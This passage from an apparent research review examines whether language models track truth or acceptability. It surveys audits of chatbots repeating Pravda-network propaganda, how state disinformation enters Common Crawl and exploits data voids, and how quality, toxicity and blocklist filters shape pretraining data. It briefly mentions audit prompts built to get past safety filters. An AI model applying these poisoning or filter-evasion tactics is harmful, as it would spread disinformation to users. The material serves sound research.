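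Testing whether a model tracks truth or social acceptability would require checkable claims that a government promotes, some true and some false. For a model trained on Soviet newspapers, these could include the true claim that the Soviet Union launched the first satellite and the false claim that Germans carried out the Katyn massacre. A model that follows what Soviet writers could say would accept both claims in Russian, while one that tracks truth would accept only the first, in any language.

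Some audits do measure falsity by language, with mixed results. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims in early 2025. The chatbots failed 55% of the time in Russian, 51% in Chinese, 48% in Spanish, 43% in English and 34% in French. The two highest rates fit the idea that state media make models repeat false claims. But the rate was nearly as high in Spanish as in Chinese, and higher in English than in French, although no single government controls the media in Spanish or English.

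Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia "engana" chatbots de IA* describes a test in which the broadcaster France 24 used a false story that a Danish student had died in an attack on a Ukrainian flying school. Microsoft's Copilot rejected the story in English and French but confirmed it in Finnish, Danish and Slovenian. Denmark and Finland have some of the freest media in the world, so domestic censorship can't explain those errors. A shortage of fact-checks in smaller languages is a more likely cause.

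A company can also build a difference between languages into its product. Euronews (2026) reports that Alice, a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex, refused to answer questions in English about Russian propaganda claims. In Russian, Alice supported Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its answers, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. Refusing in one language and answering in another looks more like a rule for the finished chatbot than an effect of web text.

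### The Pravda network in Common Crawl

Governments can also promote claims in languages whose speakers they don't control. The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. It had about 150 sites in early 2025, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), and published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read them, and The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of the sites.

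This makes the Pravda network a useful contrast with Chinese state media. In China, readers risk a penalty for contradicting the government, so its claims are both frequent and acceptable. An English-language Pravda article can make a claim more frequent even though most English speakers would dispute it. If a model trained on such articles came to favour their claims, that would be better evidence that the model tracks frequency than that it tracks acceptability.

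*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, examined how much of this material reaches Common Crawl. The archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, equal to about 0.002% of the two billion pages in a typical monthly crawl. DFRLab could not test whether a large model had learned them, because the base model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, has a cutoff of December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

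The researchers tested whether the model would reproduce older propaganda by giving it an article's opening sentence. It reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times during 2023. The model did not reproduce material from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites. How often a single article is repeated may therefore matter more than the total number of pages, although the developer's filters could also explain the difference.

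Reciting the RT article doesn't show that the model treats its claim as true. To test whether it does, DFRLab would have had to ask about the laboratories without imitating RT's text.

Brandizzi's *The Digital Poisoners* gives a much larger but less reliable count of nearly two million documents from 306 "Pravda" domains in Common Crawl for 2024 alone. The count begins in 2013, but the network started in 2022. About two-thirds of the documents were in Ukrainian or Slovak, and Ukraine and Slovakia both have ordinary newspapers with "Pravda" in their names. Brandizzi classified only about 2.68% of the documents as hardcore propaganda.

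### How often chatbots repeat its claims

In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez reported for NewsGuard, in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, that ten chatbots repeated a Moscow-based network's false claims 33% of the time. A few weeks later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a rate of 5%. They asked four chatbots 13 questions in Britain and Switzerland, repeating each question to get 416 answers.

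Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions and for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters. They also argue that NewsGuard counted answers as repeating a claim even when they flagged it as disinformation. The Decoder's breakdown, however, lists debunked claims separately, at 48% of answers. The study by Alyukov and colleagues is also narrow, because 416 answers to 13 questions are weak evidence about other claims.

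Later tests have produced both high and low rates. Pplware reports on a NewsGuard retest from January 2026, and InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) describes a study by the think tank Demos. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately uses claims that mainstream news had barely covered.

| Test | Claims in the questions | Answers that repeated or supported them |
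|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 false Pravda stories | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 claims, some widely debunked | 5% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 5 false Pravda stories | 50% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from another Russian outlet | about 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little mainstream coverage | about 70% |

Much of this variation probably comes from which claims were tested and what counted as repeating one. GDI's 70% includes answers that mentioned a claim and then doubted it. Claude Sonnet 5 presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, or about 20% of all its answers. For Mistral Large, the figures were 48% and about 34%.

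Alyukov and colleagues attribute most of the errors to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. Three of their questions concerned well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers cited a Pravda site. The other ten questions were more obscure, and 34 of the 320 answers cited one. Publishing a large volume of propaganda doesn't seem to be enough to make chatbots cite it. Centrum.cz reports that the German broadcaster NDR found chatbots citing the Pravda network in only two of 30 queries, although the network's German site had published more than 800,000 articles.

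Flooding the web and exploiting gaps in coverage are compatible explanations, because a flood has the most effect where few other people have written anything. Suppose 10,000 reliable pages discuss a claim and 100 propaganda pages promote it. Propaganda makes up 1% of the pages, and publishing ten times as much raises the share to only 9%. If just five reliable pages discuss the claim, the original 100 propaganda pages make up 95%. In one of GDI's examples, Mistral Large stated as fact that Russia had captured the village of Volnoye. The capture had not happened, so GDI found no mainstream coverage of it.

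These audits measure the effect of web search more than the effect of training, because the chatbots could look up pages before answering. FDD (2026) points out that chatbots often link to state media because it is free to read, while many Western newspapers charge readers. Measuring the effect of training alone would require testing models with search turned off.

Blocking known propaganda sites may not solve the problem either. When GDI excluded 191 of them from Claude's searches, the number of answers with those sites in the search results fell from 30 of 34 to one. The number of answers that agreed with the false or disputed claim hardly changed, going from 10 to 13, though the sample is too small to rule out an effect. Copilot stopped quoting the Pravda network's websites in March 2025, but The Decoder reports that it then began citing the network's posts on the Russian social media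 site VK.

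## Audits of quality filters: whether they select for truth

Developers can't check every claim in a web crawl, but they can score every page and discard those with low scores. A filter that gave accurate pages higher scores would remove some accepted falsehoods before training. The most widely used quality filters can't do this directly, because their designers never supplied labels showing which pages are true. Each filter uses some other property as a stand-in for quality, so it selects for truth only to the extent that this property correlates with accuracy.

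### How the main filters score a page

Reddit users filtered GPT-2's training corpus, WebText, through their upvotes. An upvote can mean that a reader found a page true, funny or infuriating. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reports that in OpenWebText, an open recreation of WebText, 1% of the 311,000 websites supplied 75% of the documents. The BBC and the *Guardian* were the largest sources, at 1.5% each.

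For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to separate two collections of text. One was a reference collection of Wikipedia articles, books and pages linked from Reddit, and the other was a random sample of Common Crawl. The classifier counts the words and short phrases in each document and learns a weight for each one. To score a new page, it adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability that the page came from the reference collection. If the two collections are the same size and the classifier is as good as possible, the score is

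*s* = *R* / (*R* + *C*)

where *R* is how likely the page is to occur in the reference collection and *C* how likely it is to occur in the crawl. A page that is three times as likely in the reference collection scores 0.75. Changing 1066 to 1067 in an article about the Battle of Hastings alters only a few of the counts, and the weights on those phrases depend on where they usually appear, not on whether they are true here.

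FineWeb-Edu, a filter from 2024, scores web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Its developers asked Llama 3 70B to rate sample pages, then trained a model of about 110 million parameters to predict those ratings, because running the larger model on every page would cost too much. Developers who use the filter usually keep pages that score at least 3. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) reprints the rating instructions, which award points for relevance to school subjects, coherence and clear writing, and do not mention accuracy.

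These instructions could even favour an accepted falsehood. A page earns its fourth and fifth points only if its concepts are simple enough for grade school. A clear lesson teaching that humans have five senses could earn all five points, while a physiology paper with the correct number would probably stop at three. The usual threshold would keep both pages, but a stricter one would keep only the lesson.

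The DCLM filter, also from 2024, selects text that resembles helpful answers. According to *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025), DCLM's developers trained the filter on OpenHermes 2.5, a set of example instructions and answers, and on posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. They then kept the top 10% of pages that had survived earlier cleaning. Most of the training examples came from conversations with GPT-4, so the filter partly selects for the style of a finished assistant.

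Newer filters often combine several scores. Li and colleagues discarded any page that fell below a threshold for writing, coherence, completeness or safety, which reduced their collection from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) describes PreSelect, which instead keeps a page if the models that predict it best are also those that do best on tests. Because the tests have correct answers, truth indirectly affects which pages are kept, but PreSelect would also favour pages about the subjects the tests cover.

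### Reliable and unreliable news

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether a quality filter like GPT-3's gives higher scores to reliable news. OpenAI had not released the original filter, so the team rebuilt it from the published description. They trained it on 240 million words of reference text, divided equally between Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText, and 240 million words of Common Crawl. The rebuilt filter correctly identified which of the two sources a new document came from 91.7% of the time.

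They then scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as factually reliable and 7,700 from outlets it rates as unreliable. The scores showed no detectable difference (*p* = 0.085). The statistical test they used finds the threshold at which the shares of the two groups that pass differ most. For groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ articles, the size of that gap is roughly

*D* = √[½ ln(2/*p*) × (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

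which here gives 0.019, or about two percentage points. Allowing for sampling error, the true gap could be around four points, or larger if articles from the same outlet resemble each other. Even a four-point gap would make little difference to the training text. Suppose unreliable outlets publish 5% of news articles, and a filter keeps 50% of reliable articles and 46% of unreliable ones. The unreliable share then falls from 5% to 4.6%.

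The result is good evidence that this filter doesn't select for truth when scoring news outlets, but it provides no evidence that the filter selects for acceptability instead. Journalists and fact-checkers object to many claims in the unreliable outlets, so a filter that followed their standards should also have given those outlets lower scores.

News is also a narrow test, because a filter could fail to separate reliable from unreliable news sites and still remove a great deal of false advertising or spam. Unreliable outlets often copy the style of newspapers, and the reference text already included some of these outlets. The ratings apply to outlets, not to individual articles.

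### What the GPT-3 filter favours

The same researchers collected 910,000 newspaper articles from 1,410 American high schools and compared 10,000 of the opinion pieces to find out what does raise a score. Articles entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than articles about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by five points, and doubling the length raised it by nine.

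Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas also had higher average scores. With the other measured factors held constant, a one-point increase in a school's average was associated with a doubling of local home values, a rise of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with degrees, or a rise of 14 percentage points in the share of people living in urban areas. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Writing from schools in these areas is therefore more likely to enter the training text, but its claims aren't necessarily more acceptable, since a rural pupil's film review may score low without offending anyone.

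The filter's scores also agreed poorly with other judgements of quality. Across 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the correlation between the filter's score and the examiner's mark was only 0.12. The essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the mark did, and answers about whether advertisements exaggerate scored especially high. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than amateur fan fiction.

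The penalty for "I" and "you" suggests that such a filter would tend to remove polite falsehoods like "Your poem was lovely!", along with other chatty comments. But it would also tend to remove true statements that people avoid making to their doctors, such as "I drink forty units a week". Outdated claims in old reference books would survive more easily, because their style matches the reference text.

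### The case that filters raise accuracy

A filter can make a corpus more accurate without detecting false claims, by raising the share of text that comes from more accurate sources. Suppose that 1% of the claims in encyclopaedias and teaching material are false, compared with 5% elsewhere. If these sources supply 10% of all claims, the overall error rate is 4.6%. If a filter raises their share to 40%, the rate falls to 3.4%. This is compatible with the news result, because choosing between kinds of page is a different task from choosing between two news articles.

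Wettig and colleagues found that the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters both increase the share of knowledge articles, academic writing, tutorials and question-and-answer forums, and of pages about science, health, history and politics. DCLM keeps more comment sections and creative writing than FineWeb-Edu does. *AboutMe* (2024) used website creators' self-descriptions to examine how filters treat different topics, regions and occupations. Neither study checked whether the claims on the remaining pages are true.

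Training on filtered text also improves models' scores on tests of knowledge. Wettig and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on equal amounts of filtered and unfiltered text, then tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects on which guessing would score 25%. Accuracy rose from 30.3% without filtering to 34.3% with the FineWeb-Edu filter and 33.4% with the DCLM filter. Developers prefer filters that produce such gains, so correct answers influence which filters they keep.

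A higher score may mean that the model saw more pages on the subjects in the test, not that the training text contained fewer falsehoods. To measure this effect, Wettig and colleagues copied each filter's mix of topics and formats but chose pages at random within each category. The table shows average accuracy over nine tests.

| Filter | No quality filter | Same mix, random pages | Full filter | Share of the gain from the mix |
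|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 51.6% | 53.8% | 54.2% | 84% |
| DCLM | 51.6% | 52.8% | 55.1% | 35% |

Most of FineWeb-Edu's benefit therefore comes from choosing certain kinds of page, while about two-thirds of DCLM's comes from choosing particular pages within each kind. Those pages could be more accurate, or just better written or closer in form to the test questions. Wettig and colleagues note that their categories don't capture factual errors or misspellings.

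Choosing the reference text carefully doesn't guarantee that a filter selects for truth either. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, first released as *The Data-Quality Illusion*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers that separate good text from ordinary web pages. Stricter filtering generally improved their models' scores on school science questions. But with most reference collections, very strict filtering made the models worse at predicting the reference text, so the selected pages were less like it.

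The filter's score depends on how common a type of page is in the reference collection relative to the crawl. A type that makes up 8% of the reference collection and 8% of the crawl scores 0.5. A type that makes up 2% of the reference collection and 0.5% of the crawl scores 0.8, although it is only a quarter as common in the reference collection as the first. The filter mostly selects pages that differ from the bulk of the web. Even if every claim in the reference collection were true, the selected pages might not be as accurate.

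### How much there is to remove

On exam subjects, the unfiltered web may contain few false claims for a filter to remove. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) searched Common Crawl for pages that shared keywords with MMLU questions. It then used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge whether each page supported the correct answer, refuted it or did neither.

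| Subject | Pages that support the answer | Pages that refute it | Pages that do neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 20.72 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 27.55 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 24.47 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 25.53 |

The figures are averages per question. In the three sciences, 92% to 94% of the pages that took a position supported the correct answer. A perfect truth filter would have removed less than 1% of all the matching pages. The study was very brief and relied on one model's judgement. It also provides little evidence about cases where the accepted answer is false, because examiners choose questions on which informed people agree.

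The same paper gives another reason to doubt that filters help mainly by removing falsehoods. Mohri and colleagues trained models of different sizes on a sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. Filtering helped small models, but with enough training, models of at least 330 million parameters predicted held-out text best when they learned from the unfiltered sample. Adding pages of shuffled words even helped some of the larger models.

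If filters helped mainly by removing false claims, a larger model should have benefited too. The reversal suggests that filters mostly keep a small model from using its limited capacity on junk. Still, the researchers measured how well models predict text, and a model can improve at that by learning which falsehoods people write. They also estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would beat one standard filter only after about 10³⁰ operations. That is about 2,000 times the compute of the largest training run they cite, so filtering remains useful in practice.

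Mohri and colleagues expect false text that looks like good text to harm a model of any size. A model trained on "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough will learn the wrong capital. Filters that score pages by style and subject are least likely to catch such text.

### Filters that score factual accuracy

A few recent filters do include accuracy among their scores. Garrod, Ince and colleagues (2026) built one for educational text in *Edu-QuRating*. They showed GPT-4.1 mini, another small OpenAI model, two excerpts at a time and asked which was more accurate. Their definition covers correctness, precision, internal consistency and the absence of unsupported claims. They then trained a smaller model to give each text *i* a score *sᵢ* such that the probability of GPT-4.1 mini preferring text *j* to text *i* is

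1 / (1 + e^(*sᵢ* − *sⱼ*))

If text *j* scores one point higher, the predicted probability is 73%. The smaller model also learned five other scores, including ones for engagement and teaching structure. Across all six scores, it picked the same excerpt as GPT-4.1 mini in an average of 91.7% of new pairs.

That figure measures agreement with GPT-4.1 mini, not with the facts. If GPT-4.1 mini accepts the claim about five senses, the filter will tend to accept it too. The scores for preschool material fell into two clusters, and Garrod and colleagues suggest that fairy tales may explain the lower one. The filter might therefore remove Santa Claus stories that nobody meant as fact.

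The researchers scored 322 million documents that had passed FineWeb-Edu's filter and kept those above the median for accuracy, engagement and teaching structure, which left 16%. Models trained on this text averaged 39.0% on nine tests, compared with 38.1% for FineWeb-Edu alone, but scores on MMLU and a harder version of it hardly changed. One run mistakenly used a looser threshold for accuracy and a stricter one for structure, and that model did slightly better, at 39.6%. Each result comes from a single training run, and no run filtered on accuracy alone, so the experiment can't show what the accuracy score contributed.

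Hojel and colleagues applied a broader label, "technical correctness", to 23.6 billion web pages. A 32-billion-parameter model labelled a sample, and a much smaller model learned to copy its labels. The five levels run from "technically flawed" to "exceptionally correct", and the top level requires, for example, formal proofs and mastery of the material. The label therefore combines accuracy with sophistication. A page that said only "Paris is the capital of France" would contain no error but would not reach the top level.

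A model trained further on mathematics text filtered using this label solved 21.3% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 4.8% for a model trained further on DCLM's general web text. But the filter also required mathematical content and signs of reasoning, either of which could explain the gain.

The researchers checked their labels by comparing annotators, and the results show how hard it is to find an independent standard. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, pairs of human annotators scored between 0.20 and 0.54 across four kinds of label. Two language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, agreed with each other at 0.81. The models may have applied the definitions more consistently than people did, or they may share tendencies and mistakes.

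A more direct audit would take accurate pages, change one fact in each, and compare the filter's scores for the two versions. A filter that ignores truth would score the altered version lower about half the time. To separate truth from acceptability, the audit would also have to include some pairs in which the false version is widely accepted and the true one is unwelcome or unfamiliar. None of these audits includes such pairs.

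### When a model rewrites the page

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training, usually to make them clearer. For example, Llama 3.3 70B rewrote the mathematics pages in the MegaMath Web Pro collection. In Hojel and colleagues' comparison, a model trained on this collection scored 41.4% on the mathematics questions in MMLU, while one trained on the best collection of filtered but unrewritten pages scored 32.3%. Clearer explanations could account for the difference, but Llama may also have corrected errors or added facts that the original pages lacked.

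Rewriting can also help a page pass a filter. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had Qwen2.5 72B rewrite 100,000 random web documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep every fact and add none. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the average rose in all 26 subject areas. About 6% of the documents crossed the usual threshold of 3 only after rewriting. If the facts stayed the same, these pages became no more accurate, so part of the score depends on style alone, and the same rewriting could raise the score of a hoax.

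In one example, a tea review's score rose from 0.52 to 2.76 after rewriting. The reviewer had called the tea "one of the most perfect cups of teas I've had", but the new version said "a user" had described it that way. This turned a person's own opinion into a report of someone else's, which changes what a model can learn about who says such things. In another example, the rewritten page ended by recommending a lesson as "practical and engaging", a phrase absent from the original. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz accept that automatic rewriting must introduce some inaccuracies, but they did not measure how many.

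A small rate of change could matter for disputed or unfamiliar facts. Suppose 80 of 100 pages give the number of human senses as five and 20 give a larger number, which physiology supports. If the rewriting model changes a quarter of the 20 to the common answer, the split becomes 85 to 15. If it changes a quarter of the 80 to the larger number, the split becomes 60 to 40. Rewriting can therefore make the text more or less accurate, depending on which answer the model treats as true.

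The rewriting model has usually been through post-training, so it may soften an insult, add a caution or leave out a claim that its raters would have disliked. A base model trained on the rewritten text would learn some of those habits before its own post-training, so an experimenter could no longer assume that its answers reflect only what people wrote on the web. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare each page's claims before and after rewriting, and count the errors removed separately from the true but unwelcome statements removed.

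## Audits of toxicity filters and word blocklists: whether they remove true claims

Developers also delete pages they consider offensive or dangerous, usually without checking whether the pages are true. The simplest tool is a blocklist, a list of banned words. A program deletes every page that contains one of them, however long the page is. A toxicity classifier scores each page, and the developer deletes pages that score above a chosen threshold. Some developers also remove whole subjects, such as biology that could help someone make a weapon.

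A blocklist that includes "sex" would delete a clinic's true explanation that syphilis spreads mainly through sex, but keep a wellness shop's false promise, in friendly language, that a daily spoonful of honey will cure syphilis.

### The word list behind C4

The best-documented blocklist is the one used to filter C4, a corpus of English pages from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot that Google researchers built to train the T5 model. The list's makers originally wanted to keep rude words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) compared versions of C4 with and without the blocklist filter.

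The blocklist reduced C4 from 395 million documents to 365 million, and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. It therefore removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, more than three times the average for the documents that remained.

Long pages are at greater risk because they give a banned word more chances to appear. If writers use such a word once in every 20,000 words on average, at random, the probability of deleting a page of *n* words is

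1 − e^(−*n*/20,000)

which is 2.5% for a 500-word page and 39% for a 10,000-word page. A long medical guide is therefore more likely to disappear than a short advert, even if banned words are equally rare in both.

Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 deleted documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Sixteen groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Some of the others contained hate speech, and some were about medicine, science, law, politics, religion and infant care. The list was especially likely to remove pages that mention sexual orientation. The researchers checked 50 deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found nothing offensive or sexual in 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay". Several of the deleted documents were about same-sex relationships, including marriage.

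The list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. A program that learned dialects from tweets and census data labeled the documents, so it may have misclassified some web pages, and it can't show who wrote them. Only 0.07% of the surviving documents, or about 260,000, were in African American English, so a model trained on C4 has little evidence of what people who write in this dialect find acceptable.

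The list also affected T5's vocabulary, which came from the filtered text. T5 has no token for "sex" and splits the word into "s" and "ex". Dodge and colleagues advise developers not to use blocklists on web text.

### Classifiers and the objections they copy

*Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers usually define toxic text as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. This comes close to defining what is socially unacceptable, because it depends on how other people react. One widely used classifier, Perspective API, was trained on forum comments that people had rated for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity groups, so it is closer to a measure of acceptability than a quality filter is. But the ratings mostly concern how commenters expressed themselves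 and don't record whether the comments were true.

Classifiers can also learn misleading associations from such ratings. If most of the comments that mention gay people are insults, a classifier may treat the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity and give a high score to the true statement that gay couples have been able to marry in the Netherlands since 2001. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found that several methods of making models less toxic also made them worse at handling African American English and text that mentions minorities. They attributed this to accidental patterns of the same kind.

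Wang and colleagues report that Welbl and colleagues, in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), reached a similar conclusion about minorities. According to Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Welbl and colleagues also found that filtering the training data reduced toxicity less than using a toxicity classifier did.

Old text causes more false alarms. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) reports that an existing classifier, when tried on public-domain books and newspapers, seemed too sensitive to words such as "fear" and "army" and tended to give higher toxicity scores to text with many capital letters. In one collection of historical newspapers, the word "bitch", which is on common blocklists, always referred to a female animal. When the researchers used language models to label text for a new classifier,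 the models reacted to almost any description of violence. A denial of a massacre could therefore score as less toxic than an accurate account of the killings.

Arnett and colleagues propose keeping mildly toxic texts with a warning attached and having a model rewrite the most toxic ones. Rewriting could make a historical collection less useful for testing the acceptability account, because it would remove prejudices that people at the time could state freely.

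Filters vary greatly in how much they delete. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) applied seven filters to samples of Common Crawl from August 2024 and counted the mentions of people that each removed. The table shows three of the filters.

| Filter | Mentions of Western men removed | Mentions of Western women removed |
|---|---|---|
| The C4 word list | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% |
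| Quality filter based on pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% |

The word list would probably have removed more if the researchers had used it to delete whole pages instead of single sentences. The quality filter removed about 19 times as many mentions of Western men as the word list did, and almost eight times as many of Western women. If true claims disappear at similar rates, quality filters remove far more of them than toxicity filters do, because they delete more text.

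Stranisci and Hardmeier also surveyed 55 technical reports and found that recent ones tend to disclose less about filtering for harm. The reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 did not mention such filtering. Outsiders therefore can't repeat these tests on the filters used for many of the best-known models.

### What filtering does to a model

Longpre and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered versions of two collections, C4 without its word-list filter and the Pile, which mixes web pages, books, papers and code. They removed pages that scored above various toxicity thresholds on Perspective's scale from 0 to 1. Separately, they removed pages that a quality classifier rated as unlike Wikipedia and books, with higher scores meaning lower quality. They also reversed each filter to remove the least toxic or highest-quality pages.

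The table gives results for C4 as percentage changes from a model trained on the whole collection. The models were trained further on question answering and recognising toxic text before being tested on those tasks.

| Pages removed | Text kept | Answering questions | Producing toxic text | Recognising toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% | 0.0% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
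| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| Least toxic | 92% | +1.7% | +15.6% | +1.4% |
| Quality score above 0.975 | 91% | +2.5% | +7.3% | −0.1% |
| Quality score above 0.7 | 46% | +0.7% | +9.6% | +1.8% |
| Highest quality | 73% | −3.1% | +9.7% | −0.9% |

The strictest toxicity filter halved the amount of toxic text the model produced, but made it worse at recognising such text and at answering questions. Longpre and colleagues also tested the C4 word list. It reduced toxic output by 25.6%, about as much as the classifier did at a threshold of 0.7, but it removed 21% of the training text, while the classifier removed 14%.

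The drop in question answering could mean that the toxicity filter removed useful true claims. Longpre and colleagues point out that it could also come from having less text to train on. But the strictest quality filter removed even more text and scores still rose slightly, so the amount of text isn't the only factor. The questions are also an imperfect test of what a model knows, because many come with a passage that contains the answer. The smallest differences in the table may be due to chance, since training was too expensive to repeat often.

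The two filters have different effects partly because toxic pages are often well written. In both collections, pages with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores than pages with low toxicity scores, and were much longer than average. The Pile's books, for example, are carefully edited but contain a lot of swearing and sex. A toxicity filter tends to remove such text, which a quality filter tends to keep. This can't fully explain the results, because removing the highest-quality pages also made the model produce more toxic text.

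A model may need examples of unacceptable text to learn what is unacceptable. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion parameters on C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. Probes for toxicity were slightly more accurate on models trained with 4chan text. The model with 10% 4chan text at first produced more toxic text than the model trained only on C4, scoring 49.5 against 41.4 on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then shifted each model's internal activity away from toxicity. At the weakest setting, the score fell to 16.3 for the model with 4chan text, but only to 36.3 for the model without it. Adding more than 10% 4chan text reduced the benefit.

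Li and colleagues suggest that a network has trouble separating a concept it rarely sees from other concepts. If each concept *i* corresponds to a direction *v*ᵢ of length 1 in the network's activity, they measure its overlap with the others as

the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*

where 0 means no overlap and 1 means complete overlap. In a very small network, this number fell as examples of the rare concept became more common. If the same is true of falsehood, a filter that removed nearly every false page might make it harder for a model to tell true claims from false ones. Li and colleagues did not test this, but they suggest studying whether their result extends beyond toxicity.

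### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers sometimes remove information because it is true, since accurate instructions for making a weapon are much more dangerous than false ones. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out documents related to biological weapons and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. They used a language model to list technical terms from documents on the subject. One version of the filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining.

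A more careful version sent those documents to a classifier before deleting any. In a later stage of training, the word list flagged 9.4% of documents, but the classifier confirmed only 5.0%. By the classifier's standard, deleting every flagged document would have removed nearly twice as many as necessary. This second check used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the targeted subject when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to each possible answer. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not noticeably decline. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, though they could still use the information if it appeared in the prompt.

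O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents that deliberately misstated the biology. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the questions it was meant to make them fail. The researchers suspect that the models learned enough about the subject from the false documents to guess better. The documents also probably failed to give the models a coherent set of false beliefs, because a language model had altered each document separately.

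Other researchers have found that filtering out toxic text doesn't reliably make models safer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can suppress precise knowledge that appears in few documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness. If they are right, a toxicity filter could leave a model ignorant of some rarely stated facts without making it reliably polite. An experimenter who asks such a model about a taboo fact could then mistake its ignorance for a preference for socially acceptable answers.

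Removing text has less effect when a model can work out what is missing. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, having removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, it scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. The share it missed doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but it still did better than its predecessor.

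The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed hacking material from the midtraining text and the reinforcement learning tasks but kept general programming skills. A model that understands programs well can probably infer many of their weaknesses, much as it could infer from census tables that a town is shrinking.

### How many true claims disappear

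None of these audits measured how many of the deleted claims were true. Dodge and colleagues sorted deleted pages by topic and dialect, Stranisci and Hardmeier counted mentions of people, and Longpre and colleagues tested models trained on the filtered data. A direct measurement would compare the accuracy of deleted and surviving pages on the same topics. It would also record whether readers object to the claim or only to its wording. For example, many sites that accept the true claim that vaccines don't cause autism would not accept an obscene rant that makes it.

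A true claim can survive the deletion of some of the pages that state it. If a filter deletes 8% of pages at random, a fact stated on only one page has an 8% chance of disappearing, while a fact stated on three pages has a 0.05% chance. The risk is much higher for facts that are hard to state without a banned word, such as many facts about sexual health or the history of a racial slur, because the filter may delete nearly every page that states them.

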